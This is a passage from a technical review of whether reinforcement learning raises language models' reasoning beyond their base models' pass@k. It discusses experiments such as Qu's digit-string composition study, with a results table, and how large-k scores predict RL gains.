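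That lead amounts to five questions gained and one lost out of 100. If each change were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. A second set of 100 questions, which needed two independent searches, gave the same split. The combined split is 10 to 2, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This is moderate evidence of a real improvement, but it doesn't show that the starting model could never have solved the questions gained. After 64 failures, its success rate on any of them could still be as high as 4.6%. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to RL favouring search strategies that the starting model already used.

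In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran RL on a true base model with a trillion parameters and tracked pass@1024 and single-attempt accuracy. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept rising. They describe this as a discovery phase followed by a sharpening phase. The base model may already have been able to produce the discovered solutions, but too rarely for them to appear in 1,024 attempts, and Tang and colleagues still regard the knowledge from pretraining as a firm upper bound. Their result shows that RL can raise a model above its base pass@1024, but not that RL can take it beyond what it learned in pretraining.

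### Complete solutions and component skills

Qu's *Primitives and Paths* offers a way to reconcile these findings. It distinguishes between whether sampling can find complete solutions with a feasible amount of compute and whether the model can carry out each step when told what to do. When sampling can find complete solutions, RL can make them more frequent. When the model has only the component skills, RL has to find a way to combine them. When a component is missing, RL is unlikely to succeed without other training.

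Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 52841 into 28415 and then 58415. Qu first fine-tuned three small models on the separate operations until they performed each almost perfectly. Qu also fine-tuned some versions on 100 examples that combined the operations. Qu then tested every version on 150 new combinations, with 64 attempts at each, and trained it with GRPO.

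| Model | Combined examples seen | Any of 64 attempts, before RL | One attempt, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 18.0% | 45.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 63.3% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 7.3% | 31.1% |

The two Qwen models could perform both operations, but RL didn't work at first because they never produced a complete solution for it to reward. With a hundred examples, they could then produce some complete solutions, and RL worked. Versions trained on only one operation stayed at zero.

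Gemma's result without combined examples is the clearest evidence against the ceiling. Before RL, Gemma failed all 9,600 attempts on the test problems, so the 95% upper limit on its average success rate was about 0.03%. Since pass@k is at most k times the success rate, even 1,024 attempts per problem would have solved no more than about 32% of them. After RL, it solved 47.6% with a single attempt. Qu found that before RL, Gemma solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. RL apparently reinforced these few successes, and what the model learned carried over to problems it had never solved. So the third premise is false in at least this case.

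Most of the findings on natural tasks fit this account. Yue and colleagues tested models that could already solve most of the problems at large k, so few problems were left for RL to teach them to solve. The model could solve the problems Zhou studied within 256 attempts, but usually not within the eight attempts of a training group, which is why RL could lose those solutions. Cai and colleagues supplied complete solutions from a teacher, much as Qu supplied combined examples. The search questions in the tool-use study combined steps that the starting model could often perform, and it already solved 77 of the 100 questions within 64 attempts.

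The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar view. It calls the debate unresolved but suggests that RL mainly sharpens a model's choices where it already succeeds and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

Some findings still conflict on how RL without a teacher affects pass@k. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) cites work in which the trained model stayed ahead of its base model after prolonged RL, but Yue and colleagues found that with longer training the model fell further behind its base model. Qu's distinction can't yet resolve the conflict, because the training methods differ and none of the studies on natural tasks measured component skills separately.

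Measuring those skills is also difficult. Some of Qu's models saw one operation only in examples that combined it with others. They failed when asked to perform it alone, yet used it correctly in some complete solutions. Qu accepts that the experiments don't show that testing component skills improves on predictions from pass@k.

### What large-k scores predict

A large-k score above zero is a good sign that RL will raise single-attempt accuracy. Of the 18 versions Qu trained, nine had solved at least one test problem in 64 attempts, and all nine improved. Of the nine that had solved none, only Gemma improved. Qu also cites Kang and colleagues, who found that pass@k at large k predicted RL results better than accuracy after supervised fine-tuning did.

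The score is less useful for predicting how far the model will improve. All ten of Qu's versions that improved had higher single-attempt accuracy after RL than their pass@64 before it. On harder natural problems, single-attempt accuracy after RL has usually remained far below the large-k score. Qwen2.5-7B solved 69.1% of the new Omni-MATH problems when given 256 attempts at each, but none of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried raised its single-attempt score above 28.3%.

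Even if a base model gets no correct answers in a large number of samples, k, it may still succeed after later training. It may already solve the problem at a rate below 3/k, learn from other problems, or receive solutions from a teacher. The result is still informative when k is close to the number of answers that RL will draw, because RL may then draw no correct answer either. An evaluator forecasting the result of RL should therefore sample answers to the training problems as well as the test problems. For Gemma, only the samples on the training problems gave advance evidence that RL might work.

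A high pass@k for the base model also doesn't guarantee the same score after training. By step 450 of training, Qwen2.5-7B's pass@256 on new Omni-MATH problems had fallen by more than 5 points, while its single-attempt accuracy had nearly tripled. Someone who can check answers automatically and run 256 attempts per problem would have solved more of those problems with the base model than with the trained one.
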